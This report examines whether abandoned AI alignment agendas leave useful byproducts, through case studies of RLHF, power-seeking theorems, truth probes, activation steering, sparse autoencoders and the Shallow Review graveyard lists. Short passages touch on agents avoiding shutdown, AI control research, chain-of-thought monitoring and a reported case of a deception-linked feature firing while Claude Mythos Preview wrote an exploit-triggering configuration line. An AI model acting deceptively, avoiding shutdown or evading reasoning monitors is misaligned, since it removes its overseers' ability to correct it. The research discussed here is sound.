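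That margin accounts only for chance. *Population Size Estimation From Capture-Recapture Studies Using shinyrecap*, which describes software for such estimates, lists the method's assumptions. The population must stay the same between the two counts, no mark may be lost or misread, being on one list must not affect the chance of being on the other, and every member must have the same chance of being listed. Agendas fit none of these assumptions well. For instance, renaming an agenda can have the same effect as losing a mark. If two of the 12 shared agendas have different names on the two lists and the counter fails to match them, the overlap drops to 10 and the estimate rises to 60.

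Fame causes a larger error in the opposite direction. A well-known agenda will be on almost any list, so the lists overlap more than they would if every agenda had an equal chance of inclusion, which makes them look more complete than they are. Suppose 10 of the 12 shared agendas are so famous that nobody would leave them out. Without them, list A has 20 agendas, list B has 10, and only 2 are on both. The estimate for the obscure agendas alone is 20 × 10/2 = 100, which makes 110 in all. This raises the estimated number of missing agendas from 12 to 72.

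Lists copied from each other have the same fault. The 2024 review started from the 2023 list, and the 2025 review drew on the 2024 one, so no two of these reviews can serve as lists A and B. A funder's record of old grants would be a better second list.

With only two lists, nobody can test whether they are independent. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three for this reason, although it found only one study that had used three. Even with more data, researchers still need to use judgement. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes an attempt to estimate how many articles a medical literature review had missed. One statistical model gave 82 and another gave 127.

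Missing agendas can change the rate of spillover considerably. Suppose 7 of the 38 listed agendas left a byproduct, which is 18%. Counting unlisted agendas as having left nothing lowers the rate to 14% if there are 12 of them and to 6% if there are 72. Some of them may have left something, but an agenda that produced a widely used tool would probably have appeared on at least one list.

### How little a small sample settles

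Even perfect lists and agreed grades would leave a wide range of possible rates, because few agendas have faded. Return to the illustration with 3 byproducts among 16 agendas. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty, contains every true rate *p* that is reasonably compatible with the observed share:

|3/16 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/16).

The square root is the typical chance error in a sample of 16 if the true rate is *p*, and 1.96 is the usual multiplier for 95% confidence. Solving for *p* gives an interval of roughly 7% to 43%.

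A result like this would count against the strong claim, because the whole interval is below 50%. It would not settle the middle claim, because the interval includes rates well below and well above the 25% threshold from the earlier funding example. Even finding byproducts in 0 out of 16 cases would not show that the true rate is close to zero, since a rate of 17% would produce that result about one time in twenty.

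Counting many more agendas would narrow the interval only slowly. With 30 byproducts among 160 agendas, it would run from about 13% to 26%, which still just includes the threshold. There may not be 160 faded agendas to count, since the 2025 compilers sorted all current work into about 70 agendas.

If the 16 agendas were every one that had ever faded, the historical rate would be exactly 3/16. But a funder wants to know about agendas that haven't faded yet, and 16 past ones are still a small sample for predicting those. The interval probably understates the uncertainty, because the formula treats agendas as independent when several share ideas and the same few researchers.

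### A protocol for repeating the count

1. Choose a closing date. Collect at least three lists that different people made for different purposes, such as a survey of the field, a funder's grant records and a training programme's projects. Save copies.
2. Write down the aim of each agenda in one sentence. Merge entries with the same aim, split entries with several, and publish the result before searching for byproducts.
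3. Mark each agenda as active, abandoned, renamed, absorbed, paused or silent. Ask a founder where the public record is unclear. Keep those that meet the definition of faded, and record the earliest and latest plausible dates.
4. Spend the same amount of time on every faded agenda, perhaps four hours, looking for later uses of its papers, code and terms. Open every source. A commenter under the 2025 list reported that one entry had real links under made-up titles, along with a critique that did not exist.
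5. Have two people grade each agenda from 0 to 3 without seeing each other's grades, and publish their disagreements. Use "unknown" where the results are private.
6. For every grade 2 or 3, search for earlier and parallel versions, and give full, half or no credit.
7. Estimate how many agendas are missing from all the lists, once with the famous ones included and once with them set aside.
8. Report the rate at each grade, with and without credit, by years since the agendas faded. Give a Wilson interval for each rate, and show how far the unknown and missing agendas could move it.

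## The best-known success stories, examined one by one

A full count by that protocol would take months, but the success stories people usually cite are few enough to check by hand. Eight of them follow, each with the same four questions:

1. Has the agenda faded?
2. Was the product a byproduct, or did its makers plan it as a step towards their aim?
3. Do people outside the original group use it now, at grade 2 or higher?
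4. Was it new, or did something close to it already exist?

A story fully supports the byproduct claim only if the agenda faded and left a new, unplanned product that outsiders use. These eight stories are famous, so the share that meets these criteria is not an estimate of the base rate. But if they don't meet the criteria, the byproduct claim loses much of its appeal.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

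Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. It helped turn language models, which at first only continued text, into chatbots that answer questions. If it were the byproduct of a failed agenda, it would probably be more valuable than all the other examples combined.

Paul Christiano and colleagues described the modern form in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). A person watches two short clips of a system's behaviour and picks the better one. A second network, called the reward model, learns to give each clip a score *r* that predicts these choices:

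chance that the person picks A over B = exp(*r*(A)) / (exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B))).

Two clips with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a clip that leads by 1 has a 73% chance. The system then learns by trial and error to earn high scores from the reward model, while people keep comparing new clips. The researchers tried this on Atari games and simulated robots. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of feedback from a non-expert was enough for standard tasks and for some that are hard to define with a formula, such as a backflip. They estimated that 5,000 comparisons would take about five hours of work, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage.

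Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 (Axios, *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board*, 2026). RLHF was the first stage of a longer plan, which his *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) dates to 2015. People, perhaps with AI assistants, would judge a system's actions by their likely consequences, and training would favour the actions they rated highly. He expected difficulties with the simple version because consequences are hard to judge and a system might behave well only until it could do irreversible damage. Iterated amplification was one of his proposed remedies, but it also depended on learning from expensive human judgements, which most machine learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 considered impractical.

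Christiano meant to finish a language-model version in the first half of 2018 and build a first amplification prototype around the end of that year. Both schedules were too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in mid-2017, similarly planned to start with RLHF and then move beyond it with debate. His team finished its first language-model project in 2019. Christiano then took over the team and refined the method until it seemed ready for production, and some team members later applied it to OpenAI's products.

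This is Christiano's own account, and he has an obvious interest in describing his most famous work as part of a plan. But *What just happened?* (2026), by Richard Ngo, one of Christiano's sharpest critics, also describes RLHF as a first step towards the "next thing" in scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors.

Ngo complains that, to a first approximation, the next thing "never came". Anthropic handed more and more of the judging to AI systems, beginning with Constitutional AI, a method that uses AI feedback in place of human feedback. Ngo knows of only two attempts at more principled oversight research inside OpenAI and thinks neither went very far. Christiano conceded part of this in the comments on his 2023 post. He had expected debate, and methods that split up a task, to start working with one of the smaller GPT-3 models, but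 was off by about two orders of magnitude.

A late agenda has not necessarily faded, though. Sam Marks, who wrote the longest reply to Ngo, leads a scalable oversight team at Anthropic. Someone could argue that the agenda has faded if it is defined more narrowly as iterated amplification, since work under that name is harder to find today. RLHF would still fail the second question, because it was a planned step. Chatbot companies also use it for its original purpose, which is to make models do what people want.

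The idea wasn't new in 2017, either. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces it back through a long line of earlier research. TAMER, a 2009 method, treated a human trainer's feedback as an estimate of how good an action was in the long run. In 2011, two groups independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning, which infers what people want from comparisons. Christiano and colleagues used that name for their method, and "RLHF" only came into use several years later. Their main contribution was to show that comparisons could train deep neural networks affordably. Under the crude rule for counterfactual credit, they would get half the credit.

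RLHF easily passes the test of use. Ngo quotes Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, who thought RLHF was too simple to work until a team used it to train a chatbot called Sparrow. He concluded, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

RLHF is therefore poorly described as a "byproduct of a failed agenda". A researcher set out to build it and did, so its value belongs under the chance of success in a funder's calculation. It is good evidence for funding agendas whose first step would be useful even if the later steps were never completed, but it provides very little evidence about what to expect from a proposal that fails.

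### Did RLHF do more harm than good?

The sum also assumed that byproducts have positive value. Some alignment researchers think RLHF's value was negative, because it made AI systems more profitable and so sped up the development of dangerous ones.

In his 2023 defence, Christiano gives three main benefits. Researchers can't study the harder failures of human feedback until somebody has built the simple version. Debate and related proposals need the same technical parts. People who build a method also learn things about making it work that theorists miss. He weighs these benefits against a small downside. In a footnote added later, he guesses "wildly" that his research on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 made powerful AI arrive a few days sooner.

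Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, made the opposite case in the comments. He thought RLHF was almost the only important difference between GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020, and ChatGPT, which had just set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated ChatGPT's effect at about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities and attributed at least half of it to RLHF. He also pointed out that Anthropic, whose staff overlapped with OpenAI's, was the only other capabilities-focused lab that had built its own RLHF system by then.

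Christiano replied that ChatGPT would have done about as well if OpenAI had trained it to imitate good conversations. He thought it mattered more that ChatGPT was easy to use and that the public had no idea how capable language models already were. He was also sure that John Schulman, whose team built it, would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good without him.

Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than it first appeared. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%, which Christiano said he could probably accept. Christiano then estimated that holding back ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks, and Habryka estimated 8 to 16. If RLHF was responsible for half of ChatGPT's effect, Habryka's figure implies that RLHF sped up powerful AI by four to eight weeks. None of these numbers comes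 from a model that anyone could check, but they suggest that the disagreement was about weeks rather than years.

One piece of evidence on whether imitation would have worked as well is a comparison that OpenAI published in 2022. OpenAI's raters preferred the answers of a small model trained with RLHF to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. Ngo cites this against Christiano. But the researcher Beth Barnes pointed out to him that OpenAI had trained the small model to please its raters, so the result probably overstates the gain. Ngo first replied that this didn't change his point much, but later granted that it could bring the number "a long way down".

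The second case is Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in early 2023. It insulted and threatened users, and Habryka took it as an example of what happens without RLHF. That inference relies on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft trained it. Even if the guess is right, one badly behaved product isn't enough to separate the effect of the method from that of a hurried launch. Together, the two cases make it more likely than not that RLHF helped ChatGPT succeed, but they provide little evidence of how long other companies would have needed to develop it.

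Any answer has to treat credit and blame alike. If other people would have developed RLHF within a year anyway, Christiano's team caused little of the harm but also deserves little credit for the good. One commenter under Ngo's post called it "a kind of accounting fraud" to count only the benefits of one's actions as counterfactual. Christiano comes close to doing this when he says that more and more people would have built RLHF anyway. He could reply that the main benefit of his work was an earlier start on the harder problems, but that benefit is large only if the next steps follow, and so far they have been slow.

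Neither man is a neutral judge. Christiano was defending four years of his own work. He had also signed OpenAI's standard departure agreement, which included a promise not to disparage the company, as he confirmed in the discussion under his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026). He doesn't seem to have withheld all criticism, since in 2023 he called it reasonable to think that releasing ChatGPT was "a really destructive decision". He says he now has no OpenAI equity, but in September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Habryka had spent two years telling people that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling AI, so ChatGPT's success made him look right.

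### Ngo's charge against the whole field

Ngo extends the accusation from one method to most of the alignment field. The field's stated plan was to advance alignment faster than capabilities, but he thinks alignment researchers did a great deal to build the products that started the AI boom. He calls this "pessimization", a tendency to produce the opposite of one's stated goals.

His evidence is a history of three companies. At OpenAI, Dario Amodei pushed for larger language models partly on the grounds that alignment research needed them. Several alignment researchers worked on WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, because they thought a model that could look things up would be more honest. A researcher who was there at the time described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". Irving moved to DeepMind and in 2020 helped start its first large language model, then led the development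 of Sparrow. Anthropic's first paper presented building a general assistant as a way to study alignment, and that assistant was a forerunner of Claude.

Much of this is hard to deny, and Marks accepted many of the examples. The argument is about what follows from them. Ngo claims that researchers talked themselves into work they wanted to do for other reasons, such as money, prestige and a wish to matter. He does not claim to know that faster progress has been bad for the world.

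His best example is the overhang argument. An overhang is a stock of unused potential, such as spare computing power, that a later discovery could exploit all at once. Some researchers argued that using it up early would make later progress slower and safer. Ngo objects that people applied this reasoning to investment, algorithms and public awareness in turn, each time assuming that something else would limit the pace, until they had justified speeding up almost everything. One commenter answered that the argument was always about how many months the world would spend with nearly dangerous AI systems, when safety research is most useful, and not about the date. An early start with less hardware could still lengthen that period. The correction is fair, but even Marks thought the overhang arguments looked "bad or half-baked in retrospect".

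Marks defended the research on other grounds. Many of the most visible faults of AI products are alignment faults, Marks argued, so almost any progress on alignment will help sell them, and the fact that this research did so proves little. Skipping RLHF would also have made later methods impossible to judge, because if debate seemed to work, nobody could tell whether the debating had helped or only the human ratings that came with it. Marks added that the present could be worse, since today's models mostly don't cause havoc and many reason in text that people can read. Marks wanted Ngo to weigh these benefits before calling the strategy a failure. Ngo answered that this would require comparisons with hypothetical histories that nobody can make reliably, and that much of the good news was luck.

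A commenter named Lukas found the gap in that answer. If nobody can estimate the size of the harm, it is hard to say that the harm discredits the people who caused it. Ngo's reply was that he is judging the quality of their reasoning, which he can see, by its omissions. For instance, the first version of Christiano's defence didn't mention ChatGPT at all. That is suggestive, but it is a thin basis for a claim about the motives of dozens of people. Christiano and his colleague Jacob Hilton both left OpenAI for a small theory group, as another commenter noted, which is odd behaviour for people in search of prestige. (Ngo thinks the rewards of working at such a company diminish after a few years.)

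It also came up in the comments that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a severe critic of Christiano's approach, had praised OpenAI's follow-up paper on RLHF, in which the team measured how far they could push the method before it broke down. Ngo said this praise shifted him a bit towards thinking that RLHF had been a reasonable bet at the time.

Another commenter's team, in research on what they called "safetywashing", found that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks they tested correlated closely with general ability. The correlated benchmarks included RLHF-style tests of human preference. A model can therefore score better on these "safety" tests simply by being more capable. This supports Ngo's claim that the boundary between the two kinds of research is blurred, though it can't show which kind caused the progress.

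Ngo worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, and includes himself in the criticism. He now works on agent foundations, and says he wrote the series of posts largely to draw talented people towards foundational research. The conclusion that practical alignment backfired helps that goal. Marks has the opposite interest, and described himself as "a central example" of the people Ngo would want to persuade to change jobs.

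In Ngo's history, RLHF was both useful and harmful because it worked for whatever companies wanted a model to do, which is why they adopted it. Any tool that reaches grade 3 will probably be somewhat general in the same way, so a count of byproducts should record who uses each one and for what. However, most of the harms Ngo describes came from active, well-funded research, and they are not evidence that failed agendas are especially dangerous.

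### Two results from theory

Logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to unproven mathematical statements, came out of MIRI's agent foundations research in 2016. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues imagined a market in which a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is provable, so its price acts as a probability. The prices meet the theory's standard if no trader whose strategy is reasonably quick to compute can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. The team proved that an algorithm can produce such prices, but the algorithm is far too slow for practical use.

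Philosophers had been putting probabilities on logical statements since the 1960s, but this standard and the algorithm were new. Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues later adapted the approach to decisions, which is enough for grade 2. The story fails on the other two questions because the result was planned, as MIRI had listed uncertainty about logic among its target problems, and because agent foundations is still active. Ngo thinks Garrabrant and a few others are making very important progress.

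A less favorable view comes from an early contributor who came up with the main result behind a paper on how programs that can read each other's code might prove that cooperation is safe. Commenting on another of Ngo's posts in 2026, this person saw little connection between agent foundations and the alignment of the AI systems companies are now building, and called the field "only" an extremely fun area of mathematics and philosophy. This criticism is more believable than praise from the same person would be, because people rarely play down work that made their name. But it is one opinion about present systems, and most of the field's defenders hope for results that will matter later.

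The power-seeking theorems are a much more plausible byproduct. Alex Turner, later a co-founder of shard theory, was working on an impact measure that penalises an AI for changing how well it could pursue a range of other goals. To explain why this might help, he needed a definition of power. He and several colleagues proved that, in many environments, the best strategy for most goals is to keep options open.

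For example, suppose an agent can go left, to one possible final state, or right, to any of three. If its goal is equally likely to favour any of the four, going right is best in three cases out of four. If the state on the left is being switched off, the agent has a reason to avoid it under most goals.

The two researchers most associated with impact measures, Turner and Victoria Krakovna, have both moved on to other problems, so the agenda has probably faded. The theorems were a byproduct of it, and people now cite them as formal support for warnings about advanced AI. A few researchers have extended them, which puts them narrowly at grade 2. They were only partly new, since Steve Omohundro had made the argument informally in 2008 and two MIRI researchers had published a mathematical version before Turner's.

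Turner himself now has doubts about how people use the theorems. They describe optimal strategies, and he has warned that real training doesn't generally find those, so the theorems are a poor guide to what a trained system will do. His warning deserves weight because a researcher gains nothing by discouraging citations of his own paper. If he is right, some of the people who cite the theorems, one of the clearest byproducts in the set, have drawn the wrong conclusions from them.

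### Two ways of reading and changing a model's activations

The truth probe is the usual success story for ELK, the search for a way to make a model report what it knows. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues took questions with yes-or-no answers and recorded a language model's activations once with "yes" attached and once with "no". They then trained a simple classifier on these activations without telling it any correct answers. It had only to be consistent and confident, which they expressed as a penalty to minimise:

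penalty = (*p*(yes) + *p*(no) − 1)² + (the smaller of *p*(yes) and *p*(no))².

The first part is 0 when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is 0 when either probability is 0. On average, the classifier was somewhat more accurate than the model's own answers.

But features other than truth also satisfy this condition, and Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed in 2023 that the method could pick those up instead. When a character in the prompt gave an opinion, the classifier sometimes tracked that opinion. Researchers do use truth probes today, but they train many of these probes on labelled examples of true and false statements, a simpler technique that is older than ELK. The method was also a direct attempt at ELK's aim, or something very close to it. That aim has not been abandoned. In 2023 Christiano, who founded the group behind ELK, still listed models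 that "know" things they aren't telling people among the problems he most wanted researchers to address.

Activation steering does better because it is a true byproduct of shard theory and has a grade 3 use. The first question, whether the agenda failed, is harder to answer because the 2024 list of live agendas still included descendants of shard theory.

The fourth question is also a problem. Researchers had known since 2013 that they could do arithmetic with the lists of numbers that stand for words. For example, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a result close to "queen". In 2022 Nishant Subramani and colleagues found vectors that steered a language model towards particular sentences, but they had to find each one by optimisation. Turner and colleagues' 2023 method needed only a subtraction, which made it easier to use and probably explains why so many people picked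 it up. But someone else could well have found it within a year or two, so half credit again seems about right.

### Causal models and Elicit

Incentive analysis, which Tom Everitt and colleagues developed largely at DeepMind, represents an AI system's situation as a diagram of causes and effects. A typical diagram has a decision, such as which posts to show a user, and a goal, such as clicks. If an arrow runs from the posts to the user's opinions and another from the opinions to clicks, the system has an incentive to change the user's opinions. In general, a system can have an incentive to control something only if a path of arrows leads from its decision through that thing to its goal. A designer can then try to cut the path, for instance by rewarding the system for clicks predicted from the user's original opinions.

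Other researchers use these diagrams, and the group has released software for drawing and checking them. Economists and decision theorists had used similar diagrams since the 1970s or 1980s, although the rules about incentives were new. The story fails on the first two questions because the diagrams were the agenda's intended product and members of the group were still publishing in 2025. Their work included a proof that any agent able to reach a wide range of goals must have learned a model of its world.

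Elicit, a research assistant that finds scientific papers and extracts information from them, came from the nonprofit Ought. Ought studied factored cognition, the idea that people or machines could solve a hard problem by splitting it into small pieces that can be handled separately. In one experiment, programmers worked on a problem in relay, each for about ten minutes, with only the notes of those who came before. Ought later moved its effort to Elicit and made it a separate company in 2023.

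Many researchers use Elicit, and its makers were early in applying language models to literature reviews, though search engines for papers had existed for decades. It is less clear that factored cognition faded. Ought stopped its experiments with human teams, but OpenAI took up a related idea when Christiano's team began to study tasks in which people rely on AI systems for the smaller parts. Elicit was also deliberate. Ought presented it as a way to try out, on real work, its ideas about breaking down reasoning. The founders may have overstated this continuity, since they had good reason to describe the product as part of the mission that donors had funded. If Elicit was really a change of direction, it would count as a byproduct, but much of its success depended on language models that other organisations built.

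### Sparse autoencoders, a story still in progress

People may soon tell a story of this kind about sparse autoencoders, which extract readable concepts from a network's activity. These tools were central to ambitious mechanistic interpretability from 2023, and their mathematics comes from 1990s research on vision.

In March 2025 the Google DeepMind team reported a test of whether sparse autoencoders helped with a practical task, recognising harmful requests from users. The team trained simple classifiers on the autoencoders' output and others on the model's raw activations. The classifiers that used raw activations did better, including on kinds of requests missing from the training data. This finding went against the team's own interest, given how much it had invested in the method. The team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority, and by the end of the year it had adopted its "pragmatic"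 programme.

Other groups kept using these tools or closely related ones. The tools extract readable concepts called "features". A commenter under Ngo's post recalled that in 2026 Anthropic reported that a feature linked to concealed or deceptive actions became active while Claude Mythos Preview wrote a line of configuration that set off an exploit. Steering vectors and simple classifiers also remain in use. People disagree about how much any of these methods can detect. Another commenter in the same discussion offered to bet $90 against $10 that people will look back and agree that no technique of this period came close to tracking deception reliably.

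Participants also disagree about which interpretability research will last. Ngo admires the early work that traced individual circuits but doesn't say the same of sparse autoencoders. Marks reports that many interpretability researchers consider their own field unhealthy and full of illusory progress, and he thinks practical uses are a good way to tell which findings are real. By that standard, sparse autoencoders have had a modest but real success as a tool for audits.

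Sparse autoencoders are not the byproduct of a failed agenda, at least so far. Some researchers still pursue full understanding of neural networks, and auditors use sparse autoencoders as intended, to find out what a model is representing. If the larger goal is abandoned in a few years, someone could easily present them as a lucky find, even though the record from 2023 shows that they were the planned route to that goal.

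### The answers side by side

| Story | Has the agenda faded? | Was it a byproduct? | Do outsiders use it? | Was it new? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | No | No, a planned first step | Yes, grade 3 | Partly |
| Logical induction | No | No, a target problem | Narrowly, grade 2 | Yes |
| Power-seeking theorems | Probably | Yes | Narrowly, grade 2 | Partly |
| Truth probes | No | No, an attempt at the aim | Yes, grade 2 | Partly |
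| Activation steering | Unclear | Yes | Yes, grade 3 | Partly |
| Causal models of agents | No | No, the intended product | Yes, grade 2 | Partly |
| Elicit | Unclear | Probably not | Yes, grade 2 | Partly |
| Sparse autoencoders | No | No, a planned tool | Yes, grade 3 | Partly |

None of the eight stories gets a clear yes on all four questions. If "probably", "unclear", "narrowly" and "partly" all count as yes, only the power-seeking theorems and activation steering pass. Turner led the research behind both, so they may be better evidence for backing a particular kind of researcher than for backing ambitious agendas in general.

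## Three published lists of abandoned agendas

Estimating a base rate requires a list that includes agendas nobody talks about any more. The closest public source is the Shallow Reviews, a set of annual surveys of the field. The 2023, 2024 and 2025 editions each have a "Graveyard" for work that had stopped.

Gavin compiled the first list without funding. An agenda qualified if Gavin had heard of it and at least one person had recently worked on it. Gavin put the ideas that "seem to be dead" in a separate post, *Appendices to the live agendas*. Most entries there are a name and a few words, with no dates or reasons. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* took about an hour per entry, and the 2025 review, produced by Arb Research, took about two. According to *Methodology*, the 2025 compilers also asked people from most of the inactive or silent agendas whether anything was missing.

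Two hours is still very little time, and the lists contained mistakes. In 2023 the appendix appeared to credit Steve Byrnes, who studies the brain circuits behind social instincts, with ideas about brain data that he had never worked on. The first version of the 2024 list left out his project, although he had just published an update on it. The compilers restored it after he commented. *Methodology* warns that leaving out a paper or a researcher is "not strong negative evidence" about their relevance.

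None of the three lists includes grades for the abandoned agendas' byproducts, so the grades and rates below are this report's own. They are based on the three reviews and the histories given earlier, without the four-hour search per agenda specified in the protocol. An agenda with no known byproduct is marked "ungraded" because only a search could justify a 0.

### The 17 entries of 2023

For 10 of the 17 entries, someone is still pursuing the same aim or a very close one. Another entry, logical induction, is a finished result.

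Debate is the clearest example of an agenda that was listed as dead but was still active. A note in the 2023 Graveyard gives its new names as "Critiques and ERO". A critique is one model's list of the flaws in another's answer, and ERO stands for externalised reasoning oversight, the plan to make models reason in readable language. Two years later Arb Research listed debate as live, under its old name, with six outputs, including a new protocol called prover-estimator debate. In earlier versions, a dishonest debater could split a false argument into so many steps that an honest opponent knew it was wrong but couldn't find the bad step. In the new version, one system splits the argument up and the other only has to estimate how probable each step is.

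Quantilizers, which pick at random from the better actions instead of taking the best one, have a similar history. The Graveyard listed quantilizers in 2023, while the main list had a live entry for "mild optimisation", the wider idea of building systems that settle for good enough. Jessica Taylor, who proposed quantilizers, appears in the 2024 entry for mild optimisation. In 2025 Arb Research estimated that 10 to 50 people worked on mild optimisation, up from a guess of two in 2023. Some of that growth is probably because the category became looser. One of the 2025 outputs, a training method called MONA, rewards a system for each step according to whether an overseer approves of where it leads, so the system gains nothing from a trick that takes several steps to work. This limits how far ahead the system optimises, whereas a quantilizer limits how hard it optimises. Someone who defined the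 agenda as sampling from the best tenth of actions could reasonably call it dead.

The entry for iterated amplification has an arrow pointing to critiques and to recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants help people judge the next AI system. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* called recursive reward modelling "supposedly not dead" and expected OpenAI to build it. In 2025 Google DeepMind had a team for "amplified oversight". The name "iterated amplification" has mostly fallen out of use, but people are still working on using AI to help them supervise stronger AI.

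Stuart Russell's "provably beneficial" AI was listed in the same year both in the Graveyard and as an active agenda. The main list described CHAI, Russell's centre at Berkeley, as still trying to turn AI research towards "provably beneficial systems". Russell hoped to guarantee mathematically that a machine would serve people, by having it stay uncertain about what they want and learn it from them. Arb Research names Russell under two active entries: assistance games, which formalise that kind of learning, and guaranteed-safe AI, which seeks proofs that a system's outputs meet a specification.

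Listing the automation of semantic interpretability as abandoned looks like a simple mistake. The agenda was to have software propose explanations of what the parts of a neural network do, whereas earlier software only tested explanations that people had thought of. In 2024 researchers at EleutherAI, an open-source research group, published *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. By 2025 an estimated 15 to 30 people were building AI tools to explain other AI systems.

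Ajeya Cotra proposed aligning "narrowly superhuman" models, which already know more than most people about a subject such as medicine. Researchers would try to get a model's best advice with help only from non-experts, and experts would then check the result. *Appendices to the live agendas* reports a "tiny followup" and suggests that the idea may survive in scalable oversight. That seems right, because the 2025 list includes a lot of work on how weak supervisors can train stronger models.

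The compilers wrote that oracle AI, a system that only answers questions, was "not dead". They thought that nearly all language model research now counted as work on oracle AI, and that tool AI, which leaves every action to a person, was a language model with a particular interface. But people proposed both agendas because restricting the system was supposed to make it safe, and a chatbot that can also browse, buy and run code no longer has that restriction. Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI, an attempt to build powerful systems that model the world without acting in it, is a better reason to count both as alive. Arb Research estimates that between one and ten people are working on Scientist AI.

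Two entries concern groups that stopped working on an agenda while others continued. Redwood Research, a safety research group, moved from interpretability to control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. In 2025 an estimated 100 to 200 people elsewhere were doing interpretability work by reverse-engineering neural networks. EleutherAI had a channel for speeding up alignment research with AI, and the 2023 compilers noted that AI research assistants "are live" even though EleutherAI no longer seemed to be building them.

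Logical induction is in the Graveyard for a different reason. The researchers found the theory they wanted in 2016. Work on an agenda can stop because it is finished, and a count of failures should exclude such agendas.

### The harder cases

HCH is an imaginary arrangement, proposed by Paul Christiano, in which a person answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, each of which can consult further copies, and so on without limit. Iterated amplification would approach HCH if every round of training worked perfectly. The Graveyard points from HCH to QACI, a plan to give an AI a goal written entirely in mathematics, which would lead it to work out what a person would want after long reflection. The 2024 review listed $55,000 in announced funding and one output for QACI. A year later, Arb Research had moved it to a section for groups that were active but had published nothing. It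 is therefore unclear whether HCH has faded. If it has, it left at least a concept, since the 2024 summary of QACI explains the plan by comparing it to HCH.

Ambitious value learning aimed to learn human values so well that a superintelligence could safely maximise them. The Graveyard rightly lists it with a question mark. Assistance games aim for less, because the machine never has to finish learning. The learning-theoretic agenda, a live attempt to define mathematically what it means for an AI to be aligned with a person, is closer to ambitious value learning, but it mainly develops a theory of agents. Because the status of ambitious value learning is unclear, it is not graded here.

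That leaves four entries that have probably faded. The best known is impact measures, which has grade 2 because it led to the power-seeking theorems. Its entry has an arrow to "power aversion", research at the Center for AI Safety on training models not to gain more power than they need. Elsewhere, *Appendices to the live agendas* describes the state of that research as unknown. It also lists one researcher, McIlrath, as working on side effects, so the evidence shows only that impact measures have probably faded.

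The "MIRI youngbloods" were evidently the small group that studied the sharp left turn, because both entries refer to Vivek Hebbar. Gavin's main list marks the group as active but describes three people as past members. Neither later review mentions the project. Thomas Kwa, one of the three, later helped measure how long a task an AI can complete, which became one of the best-known results in AI forecasting. Kwa may have learned a lot from the earlier project, but the measurements did not come out of it, so it would be a stretch to call them a byproduct.

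In market-making, Evan Hubinger's 2020 variation on debate, one model predicts what a person will believe about a question at the end of a discussion. A second model looks for the argument that would change that prediction the most. The person reads the argument, and the first model updates its prediction. Training continues until no argument changes the prediction. If all goes well, the first model then gives the answer the person would reach after hearing everything relevant. The Graveyard lists no successor to market-making, and the later reviews have no entry for it.

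The last of the four, "Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives", is a 2017 paper in which a robot chooses which of its behaviours to show people so that they can work out its objectives. For example, a self-driving car might show how it merges into a tight gap, because that reveals more about its priorities than driving on an empty road would. A single paper is at most a very small agenda. The compilers wondered whether it was early interpretability work, which would make it a forerunner of research that is still active. It stays in the count as faded and ungraded, but leaving it out would be just as defensible.

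| Entry in the 2023 Graveyard | Closest later work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious value learning | Assistance games, learning-theoretic agenda | Unclear, ungraded |
| MIRI youngbloods | None listed | Faded, grade 0 or 1 |
| Provably beneficial AI | Assistance games, guaranteed-safe AI | Not really faded |
| HCH | QACI, silent in 2025 | Unclear, grade 1 |
| Iterated amplification | Amplified oversight, critiques | Not really faded |
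| Debate | Debate | Not really faded |
| Market-making | None listed | Faded, ungraded |
| Logical inductors | Agent foundations | Not really faded (finished) |
| Impact measures | Power aversion, state unknown | Probably faded, grade 2 |
| Quantilizers | Mild optimisation | Not really faded |
| Redwood's interpretability research | Reverse engineering by others | Not really faded |
| Robots communicating objectives | None clear | Faded, ungraded |
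| Narrowly superhuman models | Weak-to-strong generalization | Not really faded |
| Automated semantic interpretability | AI explanations of AIs | Not really faded |
| Oracle AI | Scientist AI | Not really faded |
| Tool AI | Scientist AI | Not really faded |
| EleutherAI's alignment assistants | Assistants built by others | Not really faded |

Accepting the Graveyard's count of 17 failures would make the rate of spillover look high, but most of that spillover would come from agendas that never failed. It could include new debate protocols, automatic explanations of neural networks and much else that belongs to live research.

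### Reasoning oversight, silent and then busy

Externalised reasoning oversight shows how quickly an inactive-looking agenda can recover. In 2023 it was a small project at Anthropic with two named researchers. They wanted developers to read a model's reasoning and to penalise dangerous-looking reasoning in training or discard models that produced it. The project had no public output in 2024.

By the end of 2025, Arb Research estimated that between 10 and 100 people were working on chain-of-thought monitoring, with funding from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The entry does not list either of the two original researchers. The revival probably happened less because of the 2023 project than because companies had begun selling models that write long chains of reasoning before they answer.

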